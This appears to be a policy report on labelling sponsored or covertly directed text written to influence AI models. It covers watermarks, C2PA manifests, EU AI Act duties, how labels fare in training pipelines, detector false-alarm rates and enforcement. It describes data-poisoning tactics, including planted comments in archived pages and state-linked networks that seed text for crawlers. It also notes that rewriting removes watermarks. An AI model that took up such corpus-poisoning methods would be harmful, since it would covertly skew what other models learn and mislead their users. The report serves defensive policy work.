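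The organisation behind Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, may not welcome C2PA's scheme for embedding metadata in plain text. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for its technical committee, point out that the scheme uses valid characters in a way that Unicode's rules don't allow. The committee had already reviewed a proposal for two control characters that would declare the use of AI in plain text, and largely agreed that such information belongs in a format built on top of the text, such as HTML. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to disrupt searching or display, the main technical objection to earlier attempts.

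C2PA doesn't require a manifest to name a sponsor, but a publisher could choose to include that information using existing Schema.org terms. In a 2023 message about version 1.4, Rosenthol of Adobe announced support for metadata from other vocabularies, including Schema.org, which many websites use to describe their pages to search engines. Schema.org has a "sponsor" property and a category for articles that an outside party has paid to place or produce.

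The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, published a voluntary framework for adverts made with AI. IAB (2026) asks advertisers to add fields to a C2PA manifest that record whether their use of AI calls for a disclosure and whether they applied a label. The fields don't record who paid, but software could still infer from them that the content was an advert, because the framework applies only to advertising and marketing.

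### Method of production

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the version the company is adding to its models. Often a model has several equally good next words, such as "soft" and "comfortable" in a mattress review, and a random number determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check for it and estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved.

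The watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, and it contains no information about the user. If Claude wrote all 500 mattress reviews from the earlier example, a check would give the same result whether the manufacturer, a rival or a student had ordered them. Detection is also less reliable on short texts and on factual passages, where the model has fewer words to choose between.

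Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Under that article, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Organisations that use such systems to publish text on matters of public interest must tell readers that AI generated or altered it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

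Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June that gives companies a recognised way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission.

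The code usually requires two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that free-form text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. The code's drafters evidently didn't rely on C2PA's invisible characters. Texts under 200 tokens need no watermark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) equates that to roughly 150 words. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted in archived pages averaged 37.5 words, so a campaign could have AI write thousands of similar comments without having to mark any of them.

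A developer looking for watermarked text in a training corpus would also need access to other companies' detectors. Anthropic offers its detector only to a limited group, including selected enterprises that need to check their own Claude output. By 2 February 2027, the code's signatories must make their detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each one in turn. They must also give regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some other groups free access without volume limits. Freshfields' list of those groups doesn't include companies checking billions of pages for training.

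The larger problem is that Article 50's marking duty covers how content was made rather than who made it, as the European Commission (2026) explains in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. The guidelines add that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose, partly to protect privacy. An EU mark of AI origin is therefore a poor place for an author's name. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reports that the code does encourage companies to add further information about origin, and to keep anything privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive separate from the AI mark.

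The duty to tell readers about AI text has similar limits. The Hanover Institute began publishing four days after that duty took effect. AI probably wrote most of its reports, and they deal with politics. They might therefore need a label if Piro foresaw that Europeans would read them. Piro could avoid the label if someone with relevant knowledge had checked the facts and Piro accepted editorial responsibility. A quick grammar check would not be enough. Either way, readers would learn nothing about Israel's role from the label.

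A client that hires an advertising agency has no labelling duty of its own under the guidelines if it doesn't control how the agency uses AI. The guidelines also exclude most advertising copy and product descriptions, unless they make claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. An AI-written mattress advert might need a notice to readers if it promised to cure back pain, but not if it only called the mattress comfortable. The Commission also lists AI-generated fantasy novels as exempt from this duty, so Silverbook's stories about benevolent AIs are probably exempt too.

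Text that people never see may escape even the marking duty. The guidelines exclude output that passes only between machines without any exposure to humans. An agency might try to claim this exception for AI-written pages that it shows only to crawlers. A regulator could reply that people eventually receive the content through a chatbot, but the guidelines don't discuss that case.

The guidelines come closest to addressing sponsorship in their advice on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, an autonomous agent must tell the people it deals with whom it is acting for. A sponsorship label would provide the same information, but the rule covers only direct interactions, not articles that an agent publishes.

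*Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, written by the policy research centre GovAI before the code was final, argues that even labelling all AI content could fail to provide enough transparency, for example if most online content comes to be AI-generated. In that case, a sponsor's name would still distinguish one page from another.

### Permission, payment and exclusion

Other standards let site owners state what AI developers may do with a page. The oldest is robots.txt, which site owners can use to refuse crawlers. Compliance is largely voluntary, although Uuk reports that signatories to a separate EU code for general-purpose AI have agreed to publish information about their crawlers and how these handle robots.txt.

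In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's basic standards, began work on a shared vocabulary for AI preferences. A site owner could use it to state whether developers may train on a page, either in robots.txt or in the information a server sends with the page. Really Simple Licensing, launched the same year by a group of publishers and technology companies, also lets a site set licence terms, including a price. The AI developer pays that price to the publisher, so the terms don't show who paid the publisher to run an article.

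These standards were built for owners who want to limit how AI companies use their work. Someone who writes to influence models wants AI companies to use their work, so they will allow everything. A permissive robots.txt file is not evidence of that intent, because many ordinary sites also allow all crawlers.

Google's rel="sponsored" is the nearest thing in common use to a machine-readable sponsorship label. Since 2019, Google has asked sites to add this attribute, a short instruction in a page's code, to paid links. Search engines treat a link as a kind of recommendation, and the attribute lets them avoid counting one that was bought. It shows that someone paid for the link but doesn't name the payer. It also applies only to links, so it can't label a paid review that recommends a mattress without linking to a shop.

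A canary string is a long, unique code that lets people find a document again. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes one in its files because a model that trains on the answers will get misleadingly good scores. Developers can search a corpus for the code and delete the files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the code, it has probably trained on some of those files.

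A shared code for sponsored text could work much like a canary string, and a developer could find it with a simple search. But a canary string contains no information about why someone wrote the document or who paid for it. A writer who wants models to train on a text also has no reason to add a code that makes the text easy to remove.

### One labelled page on its way to a training corpus

Suppose the mattress company pays for an honest review and labels it in four ways: a notice in the site's footer, a rel="sponsored" attribute on the link to the shop, a C2PA manifest in the page's code, and the sentence "The manufacturer paid for this test" in the second paragraph. The table shows what would probably happen to each label. These predictions are partly inferred from how published pipelines work, because the available experiments did not track sponsorship notices through them.

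| Step | Footer line | Link attribute | Signed manifest | Sentence in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying to another site | Usually lost | Often lost | Usually lost | Kept unless someone deletes it |
| Crawl | Kept | Kept | Kept if it is in the page itself | Kept |
| Text extraction | Usually lost | Lost | Lost | Usually kept |
| Deduplication | At risk if it survived extraction | Already lost | Already lost | Depends on which copy remains |
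| AI rewriting | Uncertain if it survived | Already lost | Already lost | Uncertain |

A label must first survive copying, because much influential text reaches a corpus through other people's websites. Someone who selects an article and pastes it elsewhere leaves behind the footer and the code in the page's head. Invisible characters at the end of the text would survive if the selection included them. The Commission encourages, but does not require, platforms and other distributors to preserve marks of AI origin. It makes no similar request for marks of sponsorship.

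Common Crawl saves a page's raw code, so the archive includes both the attribute and the footer. It also includes the manifest if the page contains all of it. Encypher's documentation describes a link to an external manifest as the preferred method for web pages, but in that case the archived page holds only the manifest's address. The developer would have to fetch the manifest separately, perhaps years later, and the sponsor might have taken it down by then. C2PA describes public repositories of manifests, which would help if someone maintained them.

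Text extraction does the most damage. It keeps a link's words but removes its attributes, and it drops the page's head. Extraction tools are designed to remove repeated material such as footer notices, although they sometimes miss it. The same words at the end of the article itself would be more likely to survive. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, most comments survived extraction, even though comments normally appear below the article.

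A manifest made of invisible characters might survive extraction, but each byte becomes one character, so a 5,000-byte manifest would add 5,000 characters to the review. Filters that reject pages with too many symbols might then remove the whole page. If the page passed the filters, the model would train on a long run of characters from which it could not decode the sponsor's name.

Developers can avoid much of this loss by reading the labels before they extract the text. They could check the manifest against the raw page and store the sponsor's name in a record beside the extracted text. They need to check it before extraction because the manifest's hash covers the original content and would not match a shortened or reformatted version. Pipelines would also have to keep these records through every later step, and several well-known ones don't extract metadata at all.

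Deduplication can remove a label that is part of a longer repeated passage. The Olmo 3 pipeline removes repeated passages starting at 500 bytes. "The manufacturer paid for this test" is far shorter than that, so it would be kept even if it appeared in 500 reviews. But if the notice is in a page footer, the whole footer, with its slogan, menu and copyright line, might be long enough to be removed from most of the pages, along with the notice.

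Near-copies are a greater risk. If another site republishes the review without the disclosure, the pipeline may keep that version and delete the labelled one. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents did not affect whether their planted comments survived, presumably because each comment sat on a different page. Deduplication is much more likely to affect a sponsored article that appears on dozens of sites.

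The same step could also restore labels. Software that removes near-copies has to identify them first, so a developer could take a label found on one copy and apply it to all the others. This would recover some of the information lost through copying, and the developer already does most of the computing it requires.

AI rewriting is the least predictable step. In Graf and colleagues' tests, it usually removed a planted code word, which suggests that canary strings and other coded labels may not survive it. A disclosure in ordinary English might survive more often, but a rewriting model could still keep the praise for the mattress and cut the mention of payment as a distraction, unless the developer instructed it to keep such statements. A watermark would not help, since Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes it.

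Signatories to the EU's code agree to keep existing metadata marks, as far as is technically feasible, when their AI systems transform content into new output. This commitment, which IPTC quotes in full, could serve as a model here, but its wording suits a user who uploads a marked image for editing better than a developer who rewrites web pages for training. In most pipelines, extraction would have removed the marks before the rewriting.

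For retrieval, the results depend on what the chatbot's software passes to the model. If the software extracts the article's text first, the footer and attribute may be lost, as they are in training. But the software has the original page and could check a manifest then, which makes machine-readable labels much more practical for retrieval than for training.

### What a workable label would contain

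No single form of label works at every step, so a publisher would need two with the same information. A plain sentence near the start of the article would inform human readers and survive most of the steps between publication and a training corpus. For a page by Clock Tower X, it might read: "Clock Tower X published this article for the State of Israel, partly to influence AI systems." A signed record in the page's code would let developers and auditors sort large numbers of pages without interpreting the wording of each one.

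The signed record would need five fields:

- Sponsor: whoever paid for the text or directed it, with a company number or foreign-agent registration number where one exists. "None" should be a valid entry, so that software can distinguish an unpaid text from an unlabelled one.
- Author: the person or organisation responsible for the wording, under a pseudonym if necessary.
- Purpose: one or more entries from a short fixed list, such as promoting a product, supporting a policy or influencing AI models.
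- Date: when the publisher signed this version, confirmed by an independent timestamp.
- Signature: the sponsor's or publisher's own, covering both the text and the other fields.

C2PA could hold the whole label. The sponsor field needs the least new work because Schema.org already has a term for it. The purpose field has no obvious equivalent in the standards described here and is the hardest to check. A company can truthfully say it wrote a page for customers and leave out that it also wanted to influence chatbots. A fixed list of purposes would at least make that omission a specific false or incomplete statement, which an investigator could compare with contracts and emails.

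Some writers would have good reasons to fill in the purpose field voluntarily. Silverbook, for example, could use it in each file to state the aim of the AI novels. The field would probably have to remain optional for unpaid political writers in the United States, because forcing people to describe their motives raises constitutional problems.

An independent timestamp would have been useful in the case of the Hanover Institute, which published reports in August with dates from June and July. Such a timestamp proves that a text existed by a certain moment, and C2PA supports manifests that serve mainly as this kind of proof. A timestamp can't rule out that the text was written earlier, but readers would have had reason to doubt a report dated 7 July whose first timestamp was a month later.

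A signature on a label gives evidence of who made the label and whether anyone has changed it since. GovAI argues that Article 50 already requires both kinds of evidence for marks on AI content. But a signature doesn't make a label true. The Hanover Institute could have signed its statement that it had no external funding as easily as it published it.

Signatures would matter even more if developers copied labels from one version of an article to another. Someone trying to discredit an independent mattress test could republish it with a false notice that a manufacturer had paid for it. A developer that trusted the notice would then mark the original as sponsored too. To prevent this, developers would have to copy a label only if the original publisher had signed it. The timestamps would help them identify the original.

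## Could a rule be enforced across billions of pages?

A signed label helps an investigator only if the publisher attaches one. Scanning every page for unlabelled paid text would mostly produce false alarms, because such text is probably rare and its words seldom show who paid for it. Regulators, researchers and journalists have had more success following links, accounts, contracts and money. Regulators could use those methods to enforce a labelling rule against agencies and their clients, but not against most covert publishers abroad.

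### What can software detect?

An unpaid customer could have written any one of the 500 mattress reviews from the earlier example, word for word. Software therefore has to look for things that often accompany payment, such as persuasive language, the layout of an advert or signs of AI writing.

Persuasive language is a poor clue, since most people who argue for something do it for free. It is also easy to disguise. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had four language models judge whether short texts were persuasive. The models' F1 scores, which fall when a detector misses persuasive texts or flags neutral ones, were about 20% lower on average for texts an AI had rewritten to persuade more subtly than for the human originals. Half the test texts were persuasive, so even the better scores are a poor guide to how such a detector would do on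 the web.

Detectors of sponsored content work well when the sponsor leaves obvious traces. Simple rules can find coupon codes and hashtags such as #ad with high precision, according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025), but they work poorly on anything less explicit.

Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Paid to Look Like Truth*, built a more elaborate detector for misleading advertorials, adverts in the form of news articles. It looks for typical page elements, such as customer-review sections, and for 103 stock phrases from legal disclaimers. It then checks the site's reputation with outside security services. They tested it on 731 pages linked from adverts on news sites. It found 60% of the 229 advertorials and wrongly flagged none of the 502 ordinary adverts.

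That is a good result for a study of advertorials, but a regulator couldn't rely on it for the whole web. A detector that makes no mistakes on 502 pages could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, or 12 million false alarms across 2 billion pages. The test also compared advertorials with other adverts, not with honest articles. The detector partly recognises advertorials by their disclaimers, so it would be least useful against a sponsor who left them out.

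AI writing is easier to test for at scale, but it is now so common that it is a weak sign of sponsorship. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with enough text to test contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. Even a perfect detector of AI writing would therefore flag almost a quarter of these pages, most of which would belong to small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. It would also miss any paid article that a person wrote.

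Their study also shows that a detector can make far more mistakes on real web pages than on test data. They set their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, to wrongly flag 1% of human-written text in standard test sets. It flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from AI, and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. A detector could therefore flag a business's whole site because of its web design.

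Pangram's paid detector did far better, flagging only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. But Pangram charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues could use it only on a small sample. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports very low false-alarm rates for the paid detectors from Pangram and GPTZero, though those rates rose considerably when the researchers counted essays the detectors had classed as a mix of human and AI writing. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) still describes false alarms as a major challenge for the field.

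Detectors are even weaker in languages other than English. The open Pangram model caught 36% of AI-written texts in a non-English test set, and the paid one caught 71%. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh text, setting them to wrongly flag 1% of human-written text. None caught more than 1.3% of the machine-written passages, barely better than flagging at random. Detection may therefore fail in languages with little writing online, where state media's share of the text tends to be largest.

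### Why would most flags be wrong?

Suppose a crawl contains 2 billion pages and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 200,000, break a labelling rule. (Visokay and colleagues report an average of 2.74 billion captures per Common Crawl release, 1.59 billion of them with enough text to test, so 2 billion is a fair round number. The violation rate is a guess.) Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful pages.

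The detector finds 180,000 violations. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,999,800,000 pages, or almost 20 million. About 0.9% of its flags are therefore correct (180,000 ÷ (180,000 + 19,998,000)). The table compares this detector with one that has a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The last row assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and works 1,800 hours a year.

| | 1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
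|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Lawful pages flagged | 19,998,000 | 199,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 47% |
| Time to review every flag | about 930 person-years | about 18 person-years |

The false-alarm rate matters most because almost every page is lawful. If the first detector caught every violation instead of 90%, the share of its flags that are correct would rise only to 1%. If violations were ten times as common, that share would still be only 8%. Pangram's paid detector had a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% on the older pages, but it detects AI writing, which is usually lawful. None of the sponsorship detectors described here has shown a rate that low.

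Requiring two detectors to agree could reduce false alarms. Visokay and colleagues checked how often their two detectors made the same mistake on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If two sponsorship detectors were equally independent, and a regulator acted only on pages that both flagged, the 20 million false alarms would fall to about 200,000, and about 45% of the remaining flags would be right. The regulator would also miss some real violations, probably around a tenth of those that one detector finds.

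If about half the flags on a list of pages are right, the list is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it would be a very poor basis for fining publishers or deleting their pages. Reviewers could also save time by reviewing whole sites instead of individual pages, because checking one faulty template might clear thousands of flags.

### Do people disclose payment when they have to?

Social media offers the best evidence on compliance, because influencers in many countries already have to label paid posts. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Mathur and colleagues, who found disclosures on only about 10% of affiliate content (content with links that earn the creator a commission on sales) on YouTube and Pinterest. It also cites a 2020 study by Zarei and colleagues, who estimated that 17.7% of influencers' posts without a sponsorship declaration were sponsored.

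*Turning Trust to Transactions* (Sun, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined 2 million YouTube videos from 2015 to 2024. Of the roughly 140,000 English-language videos with affiliate links, 54% had no written disclosure. Only 12% clearly met the FTC's standard, and another 19% possibly did. Clear compliance rose from 5.5% before 2018 to 14.5% afterwards. Channels with more than a million subscribers did worst, so having a large audience did not seem to make creators more careful.

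The researchers found the affiliate links by having an automated browser click on each link and record every redirect to the final page. These redirects often revealed commission tracking that was not apparent in the visible link. Their classifier achieved F1 scores of 93% to 96%, compared with 18% to 23% for earlier methods that looked only for known patterns in the links. Text aimed at AI training usually has no commission tracking to detect, because its sponsor is paying for words that a model will learn, not for clicks.

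Compliance was much higher when disclosure was automatic. YouTube's Shopping feature adds the words "Earns commission" to affiliate products, and 62% of the videos in the researchers' Shopping sample clearly complied, compared with 13% of ordinary videos from the same year. Creators who use the feature may be more careful anyway, but the gap was still about 45 percentage points after the researchers balanced the samples by topic and channel size. Publishing software such as WordPress could offer a similar tick box for paid articles, though covert sponsors could leave it unticked.

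European checks have also found many violations. The European Commission and national authorities checked 576 influencers for a sweep published in February 2024. Nearly all (97%) posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically labelled it, according to *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*, a notice from ICPEN, an international network of consumer agencies. The authorities marked 358 of the influencers for further investigation, EUbusiness reported. In France, the consumer authority found irregularities at more than half of the nearly 260 influencers it checked in 2024, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. These irregularities may have included offences other than missing labels.

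Registration does not guarantee disclosure either. In *Across Platforms and Languages*, Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2024) studied 292,315 posts by 150 influencers who had publicly registered with the Dutch media regulator, and found that the influencers still disclosed too little of their advertising.

The most encouraging figure comes from the UK's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). Its *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025) reports that 438 of 769 likely adverts (57%) from a random sample of accounts were adequately labelled. This is compatible with the EU's 20%, which is the share of influencers who label their adverts consistently, not the share of adverts that are labelled. Among accounts that the ASA had already monitored in 2021, the share of adverts with adequate labels rose from 35% to 49%. The ASA attributes the rise partly to its own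 enforcement, though it also changed its method between the two reports.

Disclosure is much worse in some sectors. The ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026) found adequate labels on 20% of 276 travel adverts and no attempt at a label on 69%. The ASA chose this sector because of its poor record, so these figures are not typical.

Compliance among people who write for AI systems could easily be lower. The ASA received more than 3,500 complaints about influencer advertising in 2024, and accounts that had attracted complaints or sanctions complied less than others. A website visited almost entirely by crawlers is unlikely to attract complaints because so few people see it.

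### How Wikipedia polices paid editing

Wikipedia already has a disclosure rule for text that models learn from. In June 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, required paid editors to disclose their employer or affiliation, according to Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2014). The year before, volunteers had exposed Wiki-PR, a Texas firm that edited clients' pages through a network of accounts. Wikipedia blocked or banned more than 250 of these accounts.

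The Signpost expected the new rule to be so broad that the Wikimedia Foundation would have to enforce it selectively to spare well-meaning editors. The foundation's *Terms of use/FAQ on paid contributions without disclosure* narrows the rule with an example. A professor must disclose the payment if their university pays them for a Wikipedia article about the university, but not if they draw an ordinary salary and the university merely encourages staff to contribute. The test is whether the professor was paid for particular text, which an investigator can check, rather than what the professor hopes the text will achieve.

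Wikipedia's investigators have an advantage over anyone policing the open web, because the site records every change with a time and an account name or network address. No comparable public log links the authors of pages on separate websites. In 2007 the programmer Virgil Griffith used Wikipedia's records to match anonymous edits with the companies and organisations whose networks they came from. In 2015 volunteers found 381 linked accounts whose operators had demanded money from businesses whose draft articles had been rejected.

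Even so, paid editors can escape notice for years. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a British nonprofit newsroom, reported in January 2026 that the London public relations firm Portland Communications had used middlemen to make undisclosed edits for clients including Qatar. The alleged edits date from 2016 to 2024. Portland says it has no relationship with the contractor named in the report and strictly follows online platforms' guidelines, according to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*.

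TBIJ stresses in *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* that its investigation mainly showed how difficult paid, slanted editing is. Much of that difficulty comes from other editors, who can remove a slanted passage whether or not they know who paid for it. On an ordinary website, only the owner can remove such a passage, and the owner may be the one who paid for it.

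### Six ways to enforce a labelling rule

A regulator could combine several strategies, which differ in what they cost, what they miss and how well they work abroad.

| Strategy | Main cost | Blind spot | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every page | Human review of false alarms | Paid text that reads like unpaid text | Can flag pages anywhere, but fines need local jurisdiction |
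| Sampling audits | Expert reviewers | Rare or well-hidden violations | Can measure foreign sites, but fines need local jurisdiction |
| Following contracts and payments | Investigators with power to demand records | Unpaid campaigners; work by a sponsor's own staff | Depends on foreign authorities |
| Acting on networks of domains | Specialist analysts | Text on other people's websites | Can expose foreign networks, rarely punish them |
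| Shared exclusion lists | Updates and appeals | New domains and copied text | Works wherever AI developers use the list |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection and perhaps rewards | Very small or very loyal teams | Evidence can cross borders; protection often can't |

Computing power is not the main obstacle to checking every page. Software could scan a whole crawl, but people would still have to review the pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues processed about 30 pages a second with the open Pangram model. At that speed, 2 billion pages would take just over two years, or about eight days with 100 times the hardware. The ASA's AI system reviewed 28 million adverts in 2024, according to the law firm RPC's note *ASA & CAP's focus on AI influencer ad disclosures*.

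Sampling audits need far fewer reviewers. For its 2025 report, the ASA used software to set aside 1,715 of 3,734 posts as unlikely to be adverts, and its experts reviewed the other 2,019. This works on Instagram, where about a quarter of the posts the ASA collected were adverts. If 1 web page in 10,000 broke the rule, a random sample of 10,000 pages would contain about one violation, so an auditor would have to sample where violations are more likely, for example among the clients of optimisation agencies. That would catch more violators, but it couldn't show how common violations are on the web as a whole.

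Following contracts and payments is slower, but it produces the best proof. Clock Tower X's contract revealed an aim that no detector could have found in its articles. Agencies are a good place to start because they have to advertise to find clients. If a regulator can demand an agency's invoices and its list of published pages, one order might settle the status of all 500 mattress reviews. A sponsor can make this harder by paying through a company abroad, as Israel's campaign does with Havas's German company.

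An investigator can deal with thousands of pages at once by acting on networks of domains. Papadogiannakis and colleagues traced more than 10,000 adverts on news sites to misleading advertorials on only 302 domains. DFRLab could search Common Crawl for the Pravda network because the research organisation CheckFirst had built a database of the network's articles. A publisher that wants crawlers to find all its pages also makes its site easier to audit. DFRLab used the network's sitemap, a directory that helps crawlers find pages, to estimate how fast the English-language site was growing.

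Shared code or advertising accounts don't always prove that websites share a sponsor, since two honest businesses may have hired the same web designer. Checking for these links also misses text that has spread to other websites, and most of the Chinese state-media text that Waight and colleagues found had done so.

Exclusion lists can affect publishers that no court can reach, because AI developers apply the lists themselves. GDI suggests updating such a list as investigators identify new sites, although its retrieval test found no clear effect on how often a chatbot agreed with false or contested claims. DFRLab recommends auditing and filtering archives such as Common Crawl before developers train on them. If a shared list wrongly includes an honest publisher, several developers may drop that publisher's work at once, so the publisher needs notice and a quick way to appeal.

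Whistleblowers can supply evidence that outsiders never see, such as a client's instructions to staff. Wiki-PR's founders also ran a second firm, Status Labs, and former employees said it kept editing clients' Wikipedia articles after the ban. An insider in a large agency may know about dozens of campaigns, but someone working alone with an AI model to generate pages has no colleagues who could report the work.

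A regulator doesn't have to catch most violators if the penalties are large enough. Suppose the mattress company expects to gain $200,000 by hiding its payments and has a 2% chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed $10 million to make the plan unprofitable on average. For a large manufacturer, the UK's maximum of 10% of turnover could reach that amount. Fines don't deter sponsors who can ignore them, including most foreign governments and any small agency that can close and reopen under another name.

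### Would a rule punish the honest?

A labelling rule could lead to adverse selection, with honest sponsors dropping out and dishonest ones staying. Suppose sponsors pay for 1,000 pages that would otherwise enter a training corpus, label 600 and conceal the payment for 400. If a developer deletes every labelled page, the corpus contains fewer paid pages, but the 400 that remain all come from sponsors who broke the rule. When the honest sponsors notice that their labelled pages no longer influence the model, some give up and others stop labelling.

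Writers would lose much more by labelling their text honestly than influencers do. Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2024), in *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, studied more than a million posts by 400 creators in four countries. Sponsored posts attracted less engagement than other posts on average, but a proper label did not reduce it further. An honest influencer still reaches an audience, while a writer whose labelled page is left out of the training data gets nothing from training. The incentive to omit the label would be strongest for text that has no other audience, because a company that also wants human readers, or wants chatbots to retrieve its page, would still get something from a labelled article.

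Developers could reduce the problem by keeping some labelled pages. Silverbook's novels, for example, have an openly declared purpose that a developer might support. If a filter deleted them along with paid mattress reviews, other well-intentioned writers would have a reason not to disclose their purpose.

Supporters of a rule can reply that it makes concealment easier to punish. Without one, someone who objects to a campaign may have to prove that it was intended to influence AI models, and few sponsors write that into a contract. If the law requires a label on any page that someone paid for or directed, an investigator needs to prove only the payment or direction and the missing label. Invoices can prove the first. Common Crawl can help with the second, because it keeps dated copies of each page's code, including any label present when the crawler visited. A publisher who added a label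 after a complaint would then have trouble claiming that it had always been there.

This reply works only if the duty depends on payment or direction, because a rule based on the writer's purpose would still require proof of intent. Even then, the investigator has to find the payment and have some power over the people involved. The operator of the Pravda network in Crimea would face little risk of enforcement.

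The mattress company's reviews, by contrast, involve an agency, testers, invoices and emails, and anyone involved could give the evidence to a regulator. Labelling the 500 reviews could make them lose their influence, but if the company hid the payments, one former employee could expose every review as a violation.

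## Should AI developers carry the duty instead?

AI developers are much easier to supervise than publishers, because a small number of companies build the models that most people use, while anyone can publish text for those models to learn from. Developers also hold the training data, run the chatbots and, unlike a small optimisation agency, can't easily close and reopen under another name. But a developer usually doesn't know who paid for a page. If the sponsor declares it, the developer can keep that information and pass it on, so a duty on developers would work best alongside a duty on sponsors.

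The number of developers a duty would cover is small only if the law defines "developer" narrowly. Many people adapt open models and share the results, often with little documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study that found that only 44.2% of models on the sharing site Hugging Face had a model card, the standard page describing a model. A duty on everyone who trains a model would have some of the same enforcement problems as a duty on everyone who writes a web page.

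### The search engine precedent

In 2001 the campaign group Commercial Alert complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that seven companies, including Microsoft and AOL Time Warner, were putting adverts into search results without saying so. FTC staff (2002) declined to recommend formal action but told search engines to change their labels. They distinguished paid placement, in which a website pays for a higher position in the results, from paid inclusion, in which it pays to enter the index (the pages from which the search engine picks its results) or to enter it sooner.

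The staff wanted a clear label on every paid placement, because users reasonably assumed that a search engine ranked pages by relevance. They were less strict about paid inclusion, which could give users more pages to choose from. If it didn't distort the ranking, they asked only for an explanation of how sites got into the index. None of the companies in the complaint that used paid inclusion explained it adequately.

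A survey cited in the letter found that 60% of American internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees for prominent listings. Once told, 80% considered disclosure important, although 56% said a clear notice would not affect whether they used the search engine.

In 2013 the FTC staff sent updated advice to seven general search engines, including Google and Bing, and to 17 specialised ones. Paid results had become harder to recognise, and people had begun to search through voice assistants and social media. The staff wrote that the distinction between paid and natural results should stay clear whatever form search took. Two years later the FTC's commissioners endorsed both the original and the updated advice. In a 2023 post, FTC staff extended the principle to generative AI, writing that users should know if a commercial relationship is steering them towards a product.

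All of this advice concerns cases in which the advertiser paid the search engine. The search engine had a contract with the advertiser, knew which results were paid for and could easily label them. The mattress company from the earlier example pays an agency for its 500 reviews, and the developer that trains on them receives nothing. In its 2013 letter to specialised search engines, the FTC asked them to disclose results "based at least in part on payment by a third party", which is broad enough to cover this case. But the letter is about advertising on search engines, and a court would probably read that wording as covering payments to the search engine, not payments to the people who wrote the pages.

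The advice would apply much more directly if a sponsor paid a developer to add documents to a training corpus. That would be a form of paid inclusion, and there would be more reason for concern about it than in 2002. A search engine can add a page to its index without moving it up the results, but each document a model trains on can influence its answers.

Chatbot companies have also started to sell advertising. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees adverts on the service's free and low-cost tiers. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that OpenAI was testing adverts that open a conversation with a business's own agent.

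This could make the mattress reviews more misleading, though it doesn't make OpenAI responsible for them. If a chatbot labels the adverts it sells, users may infer that nobody paid for the rest of the answer. The 2002 letter also warned search engines not to make statements that might mislead people about how they produced a result. A developer that promised answers free of paid influence could confirm that its own advertising department hadn't influenced them, but not that everything in its training data was free of such influence.

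### What developers have to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began. The summary must follow an official six-page template. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, the template's main part separately covers public datasets, private datasets, pages the developer crawled, users' data and synthetic data. The template also covers how the developer respected limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

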